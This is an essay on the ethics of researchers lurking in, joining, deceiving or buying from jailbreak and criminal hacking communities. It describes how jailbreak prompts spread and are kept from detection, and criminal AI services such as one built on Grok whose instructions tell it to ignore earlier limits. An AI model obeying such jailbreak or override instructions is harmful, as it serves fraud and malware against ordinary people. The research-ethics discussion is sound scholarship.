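# Ethics and risks of researchers taking part in jailbreak and attacker communities

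## The communities and the ways a researcher can take part

An attacker community is a group, lawful or criminal, whose members exchange ways of attacking computers or AI models. These groups meet on public message boards, in private chat rooms, or on forums where members also sell stolen data and hacking tools. Academics have studied the criminal ones for about two decades. *The Art of Cybercrime Community Research* (Hughes, Pastrana and colleagues, 2024) reviews 99 such studies and begins with a 2007 analysis of seven months of messages from a single chat channel. People who test AI models came later, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and strangers began sharing ways to get round its rules. Both kinds of researcher face the same ethical problems. Almost none of the people they watch have agreed to be studied, and a researcher who talks to members, pays them or gives them something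 useful changes the community and may help it do harm.

A jailbreak is an input or method that makes an AI model produce what its safeguards should block. The word comes from operating systems, where it means gaining privileges that the system withholds. According to Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023), in *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, it caught on in subreddits (Reddit's topic-based message boards) when academics had barely begun to study the problem. Most people use the word only for getting forbidden output, but the paper defines it more broadly, as any malicious text that someone gives a model to make it depart from its developer's intent. Under that definition, a user who gets an English-to-Spanish translation app to answer in Hindi has jailbroken it.

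Red-teaming is attacking a system to find its weaknesses, either with its owner's consent or in the public interest. A red-teamer and a would-be fraudster may type the same words into a model, but they differ in what permission they have and what they do with the answer.

A criminal forum is an attacker community where members plan crimes or sell illegal goods and services. Most look like ordinary message boards. In their 2024 survey, Hughes and colleagues describe boards for each topic, threads that open with a question or an idea, and reputation scores that members give one another. Marketplaces add listings with prices and buyers' reviews. Much of the conversation is legal, and members use it to get to know and trust each other.

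### Where attackers meet

The venues differ in who can get in and what people go there to do. Public subreddits are the easiest to enter, since anyone can read them without joining. The best known, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, attracted 12,800 members in six months, according to Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) in *Do Anything Now*. It had over 229,000 users when Reddit banned it on 18 December 2025, according to the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2025), which also reported that Discord servers were filling up with its former members. Researchers didn't have to join the subreddit to read it, but they have to join a server to follow the same people on Discord.

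Discord is a chat service made up of servers, each with its own channels. Newcomers join a server through an invitation link, which owners of open servers post in public directories and members of private servers share themselves. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) collected 198 jailbreaks from public English-language venues between January and May 2025, and 42.9% of them came from Discord.

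Users of prompt-sharing websites upload and tag prompts, and some sites let them vote on which ones work. Shen and colleagues collected 405 jailbreaks from one of these sites, FlowGPT, more than from any other source they searched.

Many criminal forums ask only for an email address, some charge a fee, and some admit only people with an invitation. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) narrowed 16,106 listings from three such forums (Hack Forums, XSS.is and BreachForums) to 32 that involved uncensored AI models, meaning models without the usual safeguards. Twenty advertised finished applications for purposes such as writing malicious code. In the other 12, skilled users explained how to build such a tool on one's own machine.

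Sanctioned contests and bug bounties differ from the other settings because the owner of the target has agreed to the attack. A bug bounty is an organisation's standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws under published rules. Contests can be light-hearted. Rao and colleagues mention Gandalf, a game from the company Lakera in which players try to get an AI character to reveal a password.

How hard a community is to join is a poor guide to how criminal it is. A hobbyists' server may require an invitation, while Dread, a forum on the dark web (the part of the web that ordinary browsers cannot reach), is open to anyone who can solve its anti-bot puzzles. Bossi, Saccani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums*, found people openly discussing exploits and fraud there.

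### What the laboratory does not supply

A researcher can jailbreak a model without ever meeting another jailbreaker. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) gives a reason to go into these communities anyway, calling laboratory jailbreaking "a poor guide to actual adoption pathways" among criminals. An attack that a well-funded team can carry out in a lab may cost too much, or bring too little, for someone who already has an old script that works. The paper compares this to Rowhammer, an intricate attack on computer memory that researchers have demonstrated but criminals hardly use.

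Researchers studied how criminals use AI by drawing on a collection of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages spanning over 15 years. They found AI used mainly in trades that were already automated, such as search-engine fraud and social media bots. Beginners got little out of AI coding tools and did better with ready-made scripts. Models have improved since then, so these findings may not hold. The argument for studying criminals' own discussions is more likely to hold, because no laboratory test could have shown which tools criminals had decided were not worth the trouble.

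Communities also supply ready-made attacks, and some of the most effective are little known. Shen and colleagues tested 129 of the less popular prompts in their collection on GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT. Sixteen got past its safeguards in more than 95% of attempts, and eight of those came from Discord. A researcher who looked only at famous prompts, or only at Reddit, would have missed most of the sixteen.

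Forum posts can be unreliable evidence because sellers have reason to exaggerate. Hughes and colleagues also warn in the 2024 survey that skilled criminals who are careful about security probably stay out of these discussions. Researchers are therefore likely to see a disproportionate number of newcomers asking questions in public.

### "Do Anything Now"

Shen and colleagues give the most detailed early account of the jailbreaking scene. Their study covers December 2022 to December 2023, so its results are now dated. They searched 14 sources: three subreddits, six Discord servers, three websites and two existing datasets. They extracted 15,140 prompts and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, relying mostly on users' tags and manual checks.

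Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once. But 28 accounts kept sharing them for more than 100 days, and the most active, on Discord, refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days.

The study also reports 131 "jailbreak communities", which are clusters of similar prompts, not groups of people. The researchers counted the single-character edits needed to turn each prompt into each of the others, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and used an algorithm to sort the linked prompts into clusters. Only 11 clusters held nine or more prompts.

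The researchers tracked how jailbreaks spread by following the clusters from platform to platform. Prompts generally appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites 23 days later on average. This pattern weakened towards the end of the period. From September 2023 the websites supplied about three quarters of the jailbreaks, and two of the larger clusters appeared only on FlowGPT. A cluster they labelled "Anarchy" spread more slowly, taking 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to get to Reddit. In the Discord comments, they found people explicitly asking others not to spread the prompts to public platforms, to avoid detection, and concluded that the delay may have been intentional.

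Those 109 days are probably the best argument for joining a closed community, but they are also a reason to hesitate. Only a member could have found the prompts early, and members had asked that the prompts stay within the community. The figure may also understate how long attackers can keep a method to themselves, because the researchers found all six servers through a public directory and could not count prompts that never left a private server.

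The prompts quickly became less effective. Those from the 11 largest clusters had an average attack success rate (the share of attacks that get past a model's safeguards) of 0.685 against the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and 0.103 against the November version. Anyone who wants to know which prompts work now has to keep returning to the communities.

### Five levels of participation

We can divide researchers' involvement in these communities into five levels, from lowest to highest: reading, joining, talking, buying and contributing.

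Reading, also called lurking, means following a community without posting or contacting anyone. For example, the 2026 study by Hughes and colleagues used posts that the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre collects from forums and chat channels.

Joining means opening an account or accepting an invitation, which lets the researcher see what members see. Shen and colleagues joined six Discord servers and copied the posts from the channels where people stored prompts. Their ethics board did not regard the project as human-subjects research, because the data was public and the team interacted with nobody. Members of an invitation-only server might not consider their posts public.

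Talking means exchanging messages with members, either openly as a researcher or under a persona, an invented identity. With approval from their university's ethics committee, Bossi and colleagues used a chatbot that posed as an ordinary user to ask questions in 104 live conversations on underground forums. One person told it that he had already tested an evasion technique that had come out only a month before. Another gave details of a stolen database and confirmed that he still had access to it. The researchers would not have got either answer by silently reading the forums. They kept the bot out of forums that required payment, an invitation or proof of affiliation because they judged that entering them would mean deeper infiltration and more risk of harm to the community.

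Buying means paying for entry, tools, data or services. The simplest case is the registration fee that some criminal forums charge before a researcher can see anything.

Contributing means giving the community something its members can use, such as a technique, code or a working jailbreak. The forum users who explained how to build uncensored AI tools were contributing. A red-teamer who posted a new jailbreak on a Discord server would also be contributing, even if the goal was to win people's trust.

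A higher level of participation is not always a worse act, because legality, harm to others and damage to the data can each change without the other two. Silent reading is often lawful, but Hughes and colleagues warn in their 2024 survey that people whose posts researchers have processed may suffer further harm if they later face prosecution. The posts can also contain private details about victims, which members have published to hurt them. A purchase may also be lawful (the US Justice Department has published guidance on the matter) and still fund a criminal business. Asking a question may be lawful and harmless, but the answer exists only because the researcher asked, so it is not a record of what members say when left alone. A Gandalf player, by contrast, submits repeated attacks with the owner's permission and does no harm.

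### The four principles of the Menlo Report

If the level of participation does not settle whether an act is acceptable, researchers need another standard. Many in computer security use the non-binding guidance in *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), which the US Department of Homeland Security funded. The report takes three principles from the Belmont Report of 1979, a guide to medical and behavioural research on people, and adds a fourth about law and the public interest.

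- Respect for persons: people should take part in research by informed choice, and where asking them would make the study impossible, as it may on a criminal forum, the researcher should apply to an ethics board for a waiver.
- Beneficence: researchers should keep probable harm as low as they can and weigh what remains against the probable benefit, as when someone runs live malware to learn how it behaves and accepts a small risk that it will infect other people's computers.
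- Justice: researchers should choose whom to study for reasons that bear on the research question and should share out its burdens fairly, so they should not single out one Discord server merely because it was easy to get into.
- Respect for law and public interest: researchers should find out which laws and agreements apply to them, be open about their methods and answer for their actions, for example by checking a forum's terms of service before copying its posts and documenting how they did it.

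Dittrich and colleagues also wanted to change how researchers and ethics boards decide whether a project needs ethical scrutiny. They tend to ask whether it involves human subjects, but the Menlo group would have them ask whether it could harm people, including people whom nobody is studying. This difference matters for anyone who collects jailbreaks. The project of Shen and colleagues did not count as human-subjects research, but they publicly released their collection of prompts, which others could have misused. They acknowledged this risk, argued that developers needed the information to build better safeguards, and reported their findings to OpenAI and four other organisations.

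## Reading and talking without consent: privacy and deception

Silently reading a forum takes up nobody's time and leaves the conversation unchanged, but the people who post there may still object to being studied without their consent. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, show how much a researcher can learn this way. They copied 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments, dated February 2018 to January 2026, from nine fraud and hacking communities on Dread. They opened no accounts, posted nothing and contacted nobody, and none of the people behind the 50,761 accounts they studied had agreed to take part. They found that 8.8% of the accounts had written 48.4% of the material, and that mentions of AI rose from about one a month before ChatGPT's release to about 29 a month afterwards.

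Covert research is research whose subjects do not know that someone is studying them. The usual defence of covert reading has four premises:

1. The posts are public.
2. Members expect strangers to read them.
3. Asking for consent is impracticable, or would change what members say.
4. Reporting only totals and patterns prevents harm.

### The argument for lurking

A post may be public only in the sense that a stranger can open the page. Benjamin, Valacich and Chen, in *DICE-E*, a 2019 guide to research on dark-web forums, admit that members of many of these forums want secrecy and do not mean their discussions for the public. They still rate observation as a low ethical concern, because it barely affects the community and because much of criminology depends on observing offenders. But Thomas, Pastrana and colleagues (2017), in *Ethical issues in research using datasets of illicit origin*,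 point out that researchers may do things to public posts that ordinary readers never do, such as running software that reveals who wrote them. A researcher who only reads the forum can reasonably answer this by promising not to try, but members' privacy then depends on the researcher's restraint, whether or not the forum is open.

The second premise is true as a prediction. Benjamin and colleagues note that the more knowledgeable criminals hold back on forums because they suspect that police are reading. But people can expect to be watched without agreeing to it, and they may accept one kind of reader and object to another. Zent, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Individual*, held nine workshops with 64 people from four lawful online communities: Wikipedia, the subreddit r/AskHistorians, a site where patients post news of their health, and a site for people recovering from addiction.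 A member of the health site wanted to know the goal of "taking all of that public information". On the recovery site, members' tolerance for bots in their meetings depended on what the bots recorded. It seems right that anybody who posts on an open board accepts readers whose motives they will never learn, but this is a less convincing defense of copying eight years of somebody's posts into a database.

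Consent is hard to get. On Dread, the typical account outside the busiest 8.8% was active for less than a day, so most people would have left before a researcher could write to them. A public announcement would put the rest on their guard. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a market vendor who posts false information because she knows that someone is measuring her. They also cite the British Society of Criminology, which allows covert research "where the ends might be thought to justify the means". But researchers who cannot get consent from everyone should still seek it where possible, since moderators can sometimes speak for a group and a few members may agree to an interview. Being unable to get consent does not by itself justify going without it, which is why the Menlo Report directs such researchers to an ethics board for a waiver.

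The Dread study tests the fourth premise most severely. Sundriyal and colleagues printed no usernames or distinctive quotations, because they feared that someone could match prolific users to accounts elsewhere. They also planned to share their aggregate findings with law enforcement before publication, and they suggested which users to target. They had sorted the nine communities into six stages of fraud, from hacking tools to money laundering, and found 89 accounts that were active in all of the last three stages and at least one of the first three. They argued that disrupting these "full-chain operators" could achieve far more than pursuing thousands of casual users.

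The paper names none of the 89, but anyone with a copy of the same posts could reproduce the list by applying the published definition. Aggregation therefore protects these people from casual readers but does little against police or rival criminals, who can do them the most damage. The definition is also based on where people posted, not what they did, so it would include a journalist or an undercover officer who had commented in the same places.

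Few readers will object to research that harms a fraud network, but a researcher who defends it on those grounds is no longer claiming that it harms nobody, and has to show that the harm is justified. Whether it is can depend on where the network's members live. Thomas and colleagues cite the Philippines in 2016, where suspected drug dealers were being murdered without trial, and warn researchers who hold data from online drug markets to make sure that it does not contribute to such abuse.

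### Four places to read

The argument for reading without consent is strongest on a public subreddit. People post there for strangers to read, and nobody could collect consent forms from everyone on a board as large as r/ChatGPTJailbreak was. Most of the remaining ethical questions concern how the researcher stores and reports the posts. Reddit has since banned that subreddit, so anyone who copied it beforehand now holds posts that the public can no longer read on Reddit, and "it's public anyway" is no longer true of that copy.

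A Discord server may let anyone with the link join, making it as easy to enter as a subreddit, but forbid research in its rules. The moderators of such a server have already refused consent. Members who have read the rules have some reason to expect that researchers will stay away, and a researcher who wants an exception can ask the moderators.

Some researchers disregard such rules, seeing them as irrelevant or contrary to members' interests, according to Zent and colleagues. Zent and colleagues want researchers to follow community rules, but they designed their framework for research that fits a community's values, and say it applies less well where the two fundamentally conflict. This suggests treating a hobbyists' server differently from a criminal one. If members swap jailbreaks for fun, the researcher should respect the rule or persuade the moderators to waive it. If they sell stolen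 data, the rule may exist mainly to keep them from getting caught, and it deserves less weight. Even then, the researcher should be able to explain why they could not use a forum without such a rule.

Entering a private group under a persona is harder to defend. The posts are not public, and members speak freely because they are mistaken about who is present. The justification then depends on showing that the study is important and that asking for consent would ruin it. Benjamin and colleagues would rule out any community that requires a referral from a member, since getting one usually means building a relationship with someone in order to use it. They leave forums that charge for entry to case-by-case judgement.

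Other researchers do study invitation-only forums covertly. Mischinger, Pastrana and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating and Comparing Discussion Topics in Multilingual Underground Forums*, ran a hidden crawler (a program that copies pages automatically) on a Russian-English criminal forum for about a year and a half, with their ethics board's approval. It collected about 1.1 million posts going back 18 years. They considered secrecy critical because the forum's operators would probably have banned the crawler if they had noticed it. The forum reports about 85,000 registered members, so nobody posting there could have thought they were among friends, as thirty people in a private chat might well think. The size of a group and what its members do there probably matter more than whether it requires an invitation.

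The last case is a leaked copy of a forum's private messages. In 2016 somebody leaked the database of nulled.io, a criminal forum, with 536,064 user accounts and 800,593 personal messages. Strangers can now read those messages only because of the leak. Thomas and colleagues reviewed more than 20 papers that used data of illicit origin, and they found the same justifications coming up again and again. Their replies are worth having in full:

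- "Others have already published on this data." The earlier work may have been unethical by current standards, and a new use needs its own defence.
- "The data is public." Researchers must still consider what their use of it could do to people, and may still need an ethics board's approval.
- "The harm has already happened." This holds only if the study identifies nobody, and it may also require secure storage. With some material, such as images of child abuse, every viewing does further harm.
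- "Criminals use this data already." Defensive research may be ethical if it prevents harm without causing greater harm.
- "We cannot do the research without it." This may be a good reason if the public benefits enough and the study adds no harm.

Many projects would not meet the standard set by the last reply. Poor and Davidson were collecting public pages from the crowdfunding site Patreon when hackers published its entire database in 2015. They wanted the extra data but decided not to use it because they could not reliably separate private material from public, users had not consented, using the leak might legitimize the theft, and the public pages already gave them what they needed. By contrast, Thomas and colleagues found that none of the studies of leaked criminal forums they discussed had used safeguards to protect the data. Some researchers had re-released leaked datasets with private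 information still in them.

Someone who collects jailbreaks is in much the same position as Poor and Davidson. People post thousands of jailbreaks publicly, so only an unusual research question would require stolen private messages.

### Silence, personas and lies

Researchers can mislead members in several ways, some much worse than others. The mildest is to read posts or open an account without mentioning the research. On a forum where everybody uses a pseudonym, an invented username deceives nobody. Benjamin and colleagues rate hiding one's identity as a low concern and recommend it, because criminals who unmask a researcher may attack the researcher's university. If covert research is justified, then not mentioning the research is justified too.

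A persona goes further because it gives members a false belief to act on, such as that the newcomer is a fellow hobbyist or a fraudster looking for partners. It needs its own justification if it gets the researcher something members would otherwise have refused, such as admission or an answer. Whether it is legal is a separate question. All four communities in the workshops of Zent and colleagues opposed deceptive research methods because they damage trust between members. University of Zurich researchers drew the same complaint when they posted AI-written comments under invented identities on a Reddit forum.

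The damage can outlast the study and affect other researchers. Zent and colleagues had hoped to include developers of the Linux operating system in their workshops, but their contact in that community advised against it because the researchers' university had harmed the community before.

Lying to obtain information means telling a particular person something false so that they reveal what they would otherwise have kept private. For example, a researcher might claim to have bought from the same seller or to know one of that person's friends. General approval to use a persona should not cover such lies. For each planned lie, the researcher should be able to say what information it is meant to obtain, why no honest question would obtain it, and what could happen to the person who answers.

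The chatbot that Bossi and colleagues used shows how quickly hiding one's identity can lead to obtaining information by deception. It posed as an ordinary user and asked questions, and a man who held a stolen database told it details of the database that he might not have given to a university.

Impersonating a real person is the worst of the four because it also wrongs someone outside the conversation. The person being impersonated may lose their reputation or face revenge when members discover the deception. That person's permission would remove this objection, but members would still be confiding in someone they had not chosen to trust. It is hard to think of a research question that would justify impersonation.

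### What wrongdoers are owed

People who make a living by deceiving others have less reason to complain when a researcher deceives them. Someone who plans to empty strangers' bank accounts has no right to other people's help in keeping the plan secret, and a lie that exposes it may save the victims a great deal of money.

However, the argument applies only to the wrongdoing itself. It might justify a lie to find out whether a stolen database is still in use, but not tricking the same man into talking about his health or his marriage, or lying to him merely because an honest approach would take longer. His fraud also does not make it acceptable to expose him to violence.

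The argument that a wrongdoer has lost any claim to honesty also fails to cover the people around him. A researcher who enters a forum under a persona deceives everyone there, and cannot tell in advance who deserves it. On Dread, 71.6% of accounts posted in only one of the six stages, and the typical account outside the busiest 8.8% wrote two posts or comments. Some of those people were surely fraudsters, but others may have been only briefly curious. The argument hardly applies to a jailbreak community, since people who get a chatbot to swear have not wronged anyone. It is stronger for members who use jailbreaks to write malware, but a researcher would need some evidence that they are doing so before using it to justify deceiving them.

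### Asking openly

Reading without taking part leaves some questions unanswered. Sundriyal and colleagues found only eight mentions of AI in the Dread communities devoted to banks and money laundering. They could not tell whether fraudsters there had little use for AI or simply did not discuss it in front of strangers. To answer questions like this, some researchers have asked community members directly, without pretending to be anyone else.

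In *Interviewing cybercrime offenders*, Hutchings and Holt collected the experience of six researchers who had interviewed cybercriminals. The six included Hutchings and Holt, who interviewed each other. Three more people they approached did not reply. The sample is small because few people do this work, and Hutchings and Holt acknowledge that more interviews might have turned up new themes. The researchers advised newcomers to be open about the project, to have a university web page that suspicious people can check, and not to feign expertise or deceive potential participants.

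Researchers who were honest about their purpose were not always let in. One researcher's appeal on a mailing list drew a string of hostile messages. Forum moderators deleted another researcher's recruitment posts and threatened to close accounts. Asking participants to introduce their friends works well in studies of burglars and drug dealers, but it mostly failed here, perhaps because people who will take a risk themselves do not want to impose it on others.

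People who agree to talk may not be the ones a researcher most wants to hear from. One interviewee, a researcher, had met very vocal groups of hackers who turned out not to have hacked anything. Participants may also invent their answers together. According to the same researcher, members of the hacking collective Anonymous once used a second chatroom to coordinate what they told a journalist, largely for fun.

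Consent gives both sides an arrangement they understand. One researcher had promised participants to give data to the police only if the law required it, and had removed identifying details from the transcripts. When police asked about a suspect who claimed to have been an interviewee, the researcher had clear grounds to refuse. Another asked participants not to reveal crimes they were planning, and reminded them during the interview if necessary. A covert questioner cannot give that warning without revealing their purpose. Anyone who copies the method of Bossi and colleagues should therefore decide beforehand what to do if someone confesses to an ongoing crime.

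AI jailbreakers have been much easier to approach. In the first weeks after ChatGPT's release, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models for *Summon a Demon and Bind it*. They began with those who were most active in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. They held the interviews by video call, and many participants could show an attack as they described it. The researchers then labelled passages in the transcripts, grouped the labels and built a general account from them. Sociologists call this method grounded theory and use it to develop hypotheses, not to test them or estimate how common something is.

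They concluded that red-teaming language models means looking for a model's limits, by hand and without malice, using ideas borrowed from other people and a willingness to try things without knowing why they work. Most participants did it for fun. Many were also worried about the technology, and one wanted the public to see that OpenAI did not have its models under control. Others hoped it would get them a job. Most kept no organised record of their prompts, though many felt they should. A researcher who only lurked and collected the prompts these people posted would not have learned any of this.

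The finding that participants meant no harm deserves some caution because it comes from the participants themselves, and Inie and colleagues concede that people were unlikely to confess to crimes in an interview. The researchers also recruited among people who shared their attacks openly, and treated openness as part of the definition of red-teaming, so someone who kept a jailbreak private and used it for fraud would have been outside the study. Only four of the 12 practitioners they approached who were not men agreed to take part, so the sample was also skewed by gender.

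Even this study involved some concealment, since Inie and colleagues did not explain its aims until the end of each interview. But the participants knew they were talking to researchers and could object, unlike the people whose posts Sundriyal and colleagues copied. One man who had joked about subjugating AI systems asked the researchers not to attach his name to the remark, and they removed even his participant number.

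Together, the two interview studies weaken the premise that asking for consent is impracticable. The premise holds fairly well for active criminals on closed forums, but it is often wrong for hobbyists who post jailbreaks in public and enjoy discussing them, at least when the researcher wants to know why they do it or how they work. Convenience alone does not justify deceiving these hobbyists.

### What publication gives away

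A single quoted sentence can be enough to identify its author, whether the researcher lurked or conducted interviews. If a paper quotes a public post word for word, a reader can paste the words into a search engine and may find the original, with its username. With the username, the reader can find everything else the person has posted on the forum. People often keep the same name on several sites, and one of those may show a photograph or an employer. A researcher whom Hutchings and Holt interviewed remarked that cybercriminals, despite their caution, tend to have a larger online presence than most people. Thomas and colleagues note that researchers can also identify programmers from the way they write code.

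Removing names is therefore not enough to protect participants' anonymity. Inie and colleagues listed their participants' jobs separately from their other details, so that readers could not link the two. They also left out the participant number beside a remark about a tweet seen by about 100,000 people. But the remark describes the tweet so precisely that an online search might well lead to the person who posted it.

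The safest course is to paraphrase posts or report only totals, but both make the findings harder to check. Readers cannot compare a paraphrase with the original, which matters on forums full of slang. Mischinger and colleagues had to infer the meaning of some terms from the surrounding conversations. If a researcher misunderstands a term and then paraphrases the post, readers cannot detect the mistake. Totals leave out individual reasoning and are hard to verify unless other people can see the data. Sundriyal and colleagues will not release theirs, though they will consider requests from researchers who want to replicate the study. Thomas and colleagues favour this sort of controlled sharing, but only four of the 28 works in their comparison discussed it.

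Jailbreaks make the problem worse because a red-teamer needs to study the exact words. A paraphrased prompt may no longer work, but the original may identify its author and will help anyone who wants to misuse it.

Some people want credit for what they write or say. One of Inie and colleagues' participants was anxious not to take credit for other people's prompts, and pointed out that his blog post showed where each one came from. A researcher told Hutchings and Holt about losing interviewees by insisting on anonymity, because they were political activists who wanted their names attached to what they said. Interviewers can ask people whether they want to be named, but a researcher who only lurks has to guess. The lurker should usually leave names out, because it is easier to add a credit later than to undo the publication of a name.

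## Buying access, tools and services

When a researcher buys something from a criminal, the money may fund further crime. The harm falls mostly on people outside the community and depends heavily on what the researcher buys. Entry fees go to the people who run a forum, and payments for tools or fake accounts go to whoever made or resold them. A subscription gives a criminal AI service a regular income. Someone who hires a hacker pays for an attack, which requires a target. Some purchases, such as anything from a seller under sanctions, may also be illegal however good the research is.

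### Entry fees

Jeannot, Marion and colleagues (2026), in *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service*, paid $200 to register at exploit.in, a Russian-language criminal forum, to study the trade in crypters, tools that disguise malicious software from antivirus programs. They selected 2,949 posts about crypters from about a million. They defended the fee as the price of observing the forum, and wrote that it involved no illicit activity and no dealings with members. But the money went to the forum itself, and they credit the forum's escrow services, deposits and guarantors with keeping the trade stable. Their discussion of ethics does not mention an ethics board.

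In *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep*, Campobasso, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) compared 23 forums to find out which ones support real criminal trade. They had their board's approval and were choosier about what they paid for. They paid to register at two forums, for no more than $100 each, and bought premium membership at five, often for about $10 a month. If all five cost that little, the total was at most $250. Before paying to register, they checked what members of other forums thought of the forum. They turned down one upgrade that cost $147 and required 100 posts. They got into three other restricted forums without paying: one by invitation, one by answering questions about their skills and motives, and one while registration was free. A security company gave them data on three forums that had closed.

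The same paper gives a reason to take even small fees seriously. Fees discourage swindlers from joining and give administrators an income, so they are less tempted to run off with members' money. Even a ten-dollar fee therefore helps, very slightly, to make a forum a place where criminals can do business, and may eventually hurt the victims of whatever the members sell.

### Samples

The largest purchase discussed here was of fake Twitter accounts, which spammers use to spread scams and malware. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought accounts from 27 merchants with Twitter's permission. They bought every two weeks where they could between June 2012 and April 2013, and received 121,027 accounts from 144 orders, at a median price of four cents each. They spent more than $5,000, according to the journalist Brian Krebs's blog, Krebs on Security (2013).

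Each merchant had registered the accounts with software, which left patterns in the names, the email addresses and the time it took to fill in the sign-up form. The researchers wrote a program to recognise these patterns, ran it on every account registered in the previous year and found several million fakes. Twitter then disabled an estimated 95% of the accounts that the 27 merchants had registered, including many they had already sold. When the researchers placed new orders straight afterwards, 90% of the accounts arrived already suspended. Two weeks later the figure had fallen to 54%, because the merchants had begun to restock.

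The $5,000 research budget was small for disabling millions of accounts, but it was not trivial to the sellers. The researchers estimated that the sellers made between $127,000 and $459,000 a year from Twitter accounts, so the budget equalled roughly 1% to 4% of that annual revenue.

The team never logged in to the accounts and chose not to change the passwords, so the merchants could sell the same accounts again. They resold about 6% of them, or some 7,000, to other buyers, including spammers, typically within five days.

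### Subscriptions to criminal AI

In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) found 14 criminal AI services for sale on underground markets and forums in 2023, at prices of up to $199 a month. With their ethics board's approval, they tried to obtain working copies. They always asked for a free copy first, and two sellers agreed. The researchers bought seven other services. They also paid for three more, including the well-known WormGPT, but received nothing. At the advertised prices, one month of those three would have cost a little over $400. Another seller became suspicious when the researchers asked what the product could do, and refused to deal with them.

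The purchases let the researchers test what the services produced and identify the models they ran on. Several services turned out to be OpenAI models under a criminal brand name. But at most three of the paper's 182 jailbreaks came from the purchased services. The other 179 came from chatbots that anyone could use on two public websites, Poe and FlowGPT.

The purchases also led to little visible protection. Lin and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and both websites in late 2023. By March 2024, 150 of the 198 malicious chatbots they had found on the two sites were still available. Five of the nine services they had obtained no longer worked, three because OpenAI had retired the models behind them and two because the websites that hosted them had shut down.

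Researchers can learn a good deal about such a service without subscribing. In August 2026 the security company ThreatDown published *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, a study of Kriminal.ai. Kriminal sells a chatbot with "no filters, no guardrails" on the open web for $12.99 to $99 a month, and offers a limited free tier. In its advertising, Kriminal denies that the chatbot is a jailbreak wrapped around another company's model. ThreatDown read the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser and found a list of suppliers, with xAI's Grok as the main one. When ThreatDown asked the chatbot to drop its persona and name its model, it answered that it was Grok. It also gave its instructions when asked, including one to ignore any earlier limits.

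ThreatDown does not report buying access. Two articles on its study, SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) and SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026), do not mention a purchase either. One of ThreatDown's questions was about live search, which SecureWorld lists under the $34.99 tier, but a free user could also have asked it. So there is no evidence of a purchase, and the methods did not obviously need one. It would still have been better for ThreatDown to say whether it had paid.

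Kriminal's code lists answers from Anthropic's Claude at 15 cents each, but it does not show how the operators get access to Claude, and the chatbot did not confirm that they have it. Buying a few messages might have helped to settle this. ThreatDown also lists the paid features, such as dossiers on individuals for less than a dollar, but does not report how well they work, which a purchase might have shown.

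Subscribers pay Kriminal's operators, who use some of the money to pay xAI and other legitimate companies for access to their models. One of these companies is OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through a single connection. Lagonsin (2026), in *ThreatDown ties criminal AI storefronts to OpenRouter*, reports that ThreatDown later found two more criminal services using it, DadGPT and one called WormGPT. If a site is taken down, its operators can soon rebuild it with the same jailbreak and rented models, so a takedown may not protect people for long. The people at risk are mostly the targets of familiar crimes, since phishing and ransomware are the most common threat from criminal AI, according to Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here*.

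### Hiring an attacker

One of the most careful studies involved hiring attackers, which sounds like the least defensible purchase of all. For *Hack for Hire*, Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues (2019) approached 27 services that offered to break into email accounts and asked them to attack 34 Gmail accounts belonging to invented people. The researchers gave each fictional victim a website, a Facebook profile, a spouse or colleague, and an inbox of old business emails with the names changed. Google gave written permission, and lawyers at Google and the researchers' university knew about the plan in advance.

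Ten services never replied. Nine turned the work down, some saying that they no longer hacked Gmail. Three were frauds, one of which demanded payment to decrypt a password it had never obtained. Only five attempted an attack, nearly always by sending the victim a fake message with a link to a fake login page. The five successful jobs cost between $100 and $460 each, and $1,633 in total.

The attackers' logins to the decoy accounts were the most valuable result. Three of the services used the same automated process to get in, which let Google recognise their other attempts. Google searched seven months of its records and found 372 real accounts that the three had targeted. Without the purchases, there would have been no logins to the decoys, and Google probably could not have identified those attacks.

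The experiment put no real person's account at risk. The remaining harm came from the researchers' payments, some of which went to people who were breaking into real accounts at the time.

### What a purchase proves, and what it rewards

The best argument for buying is that criminals' advertisements are unreliable, so anyone who counted them would badly overestimate the threat. Of the 27 hacking services, 22 never attempted an attack. Jeannot and colleagues report that experienced members of exploit.in told one another that most crypter sellers were swindlers or sold poor products. The security company Rapid7 describes many criminal AI services as short-lived, deceptive or opportunistic rebrands.

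Still, researchers can sometimes learn about a tool without buying it. The market listings for WormGPT carried no complaints, but Lin and colleagues cite other forum threads where disappointed customers had complained. Reading those threads would have been enough to learn that WormGPT often failed to deliver.

Research gives sellers publicity as well as money. Mirian and colleagues kept the hackers anonymous to avoid advertising the ones that worked. Lin and colleagues named the services, listed their prices and reported which produced the best malicious code, so a criminal could use the paper to choose one. Those details also help defenders, but researchers could share that information privately with the companies concerned.

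Buying criminal services sets a worrying precedent because each purchase makes the next one easier to defend. Lin and colleagues cite five earlier studies that bought such services to support their own approach. Those studies may show that reviewers will accept these purchases, but not that a new one is justified. Repeated purchases can also distort the market that researchers are trying to measure.

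### "The seller would have sold anyway"

The excuse that someone else would have bought the product anyway is weakest for software and subscriptions. A seller can supply another customer at little cost, so a researcher's purchase adds to the seller's income without displacing a criminal customer.

It also fails for anything made to order. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues admit that some merchants registered accounts only after receiving an order, so the team's purchases directly caused new abuse of Twitter. This is one reason they asked Twitter first.

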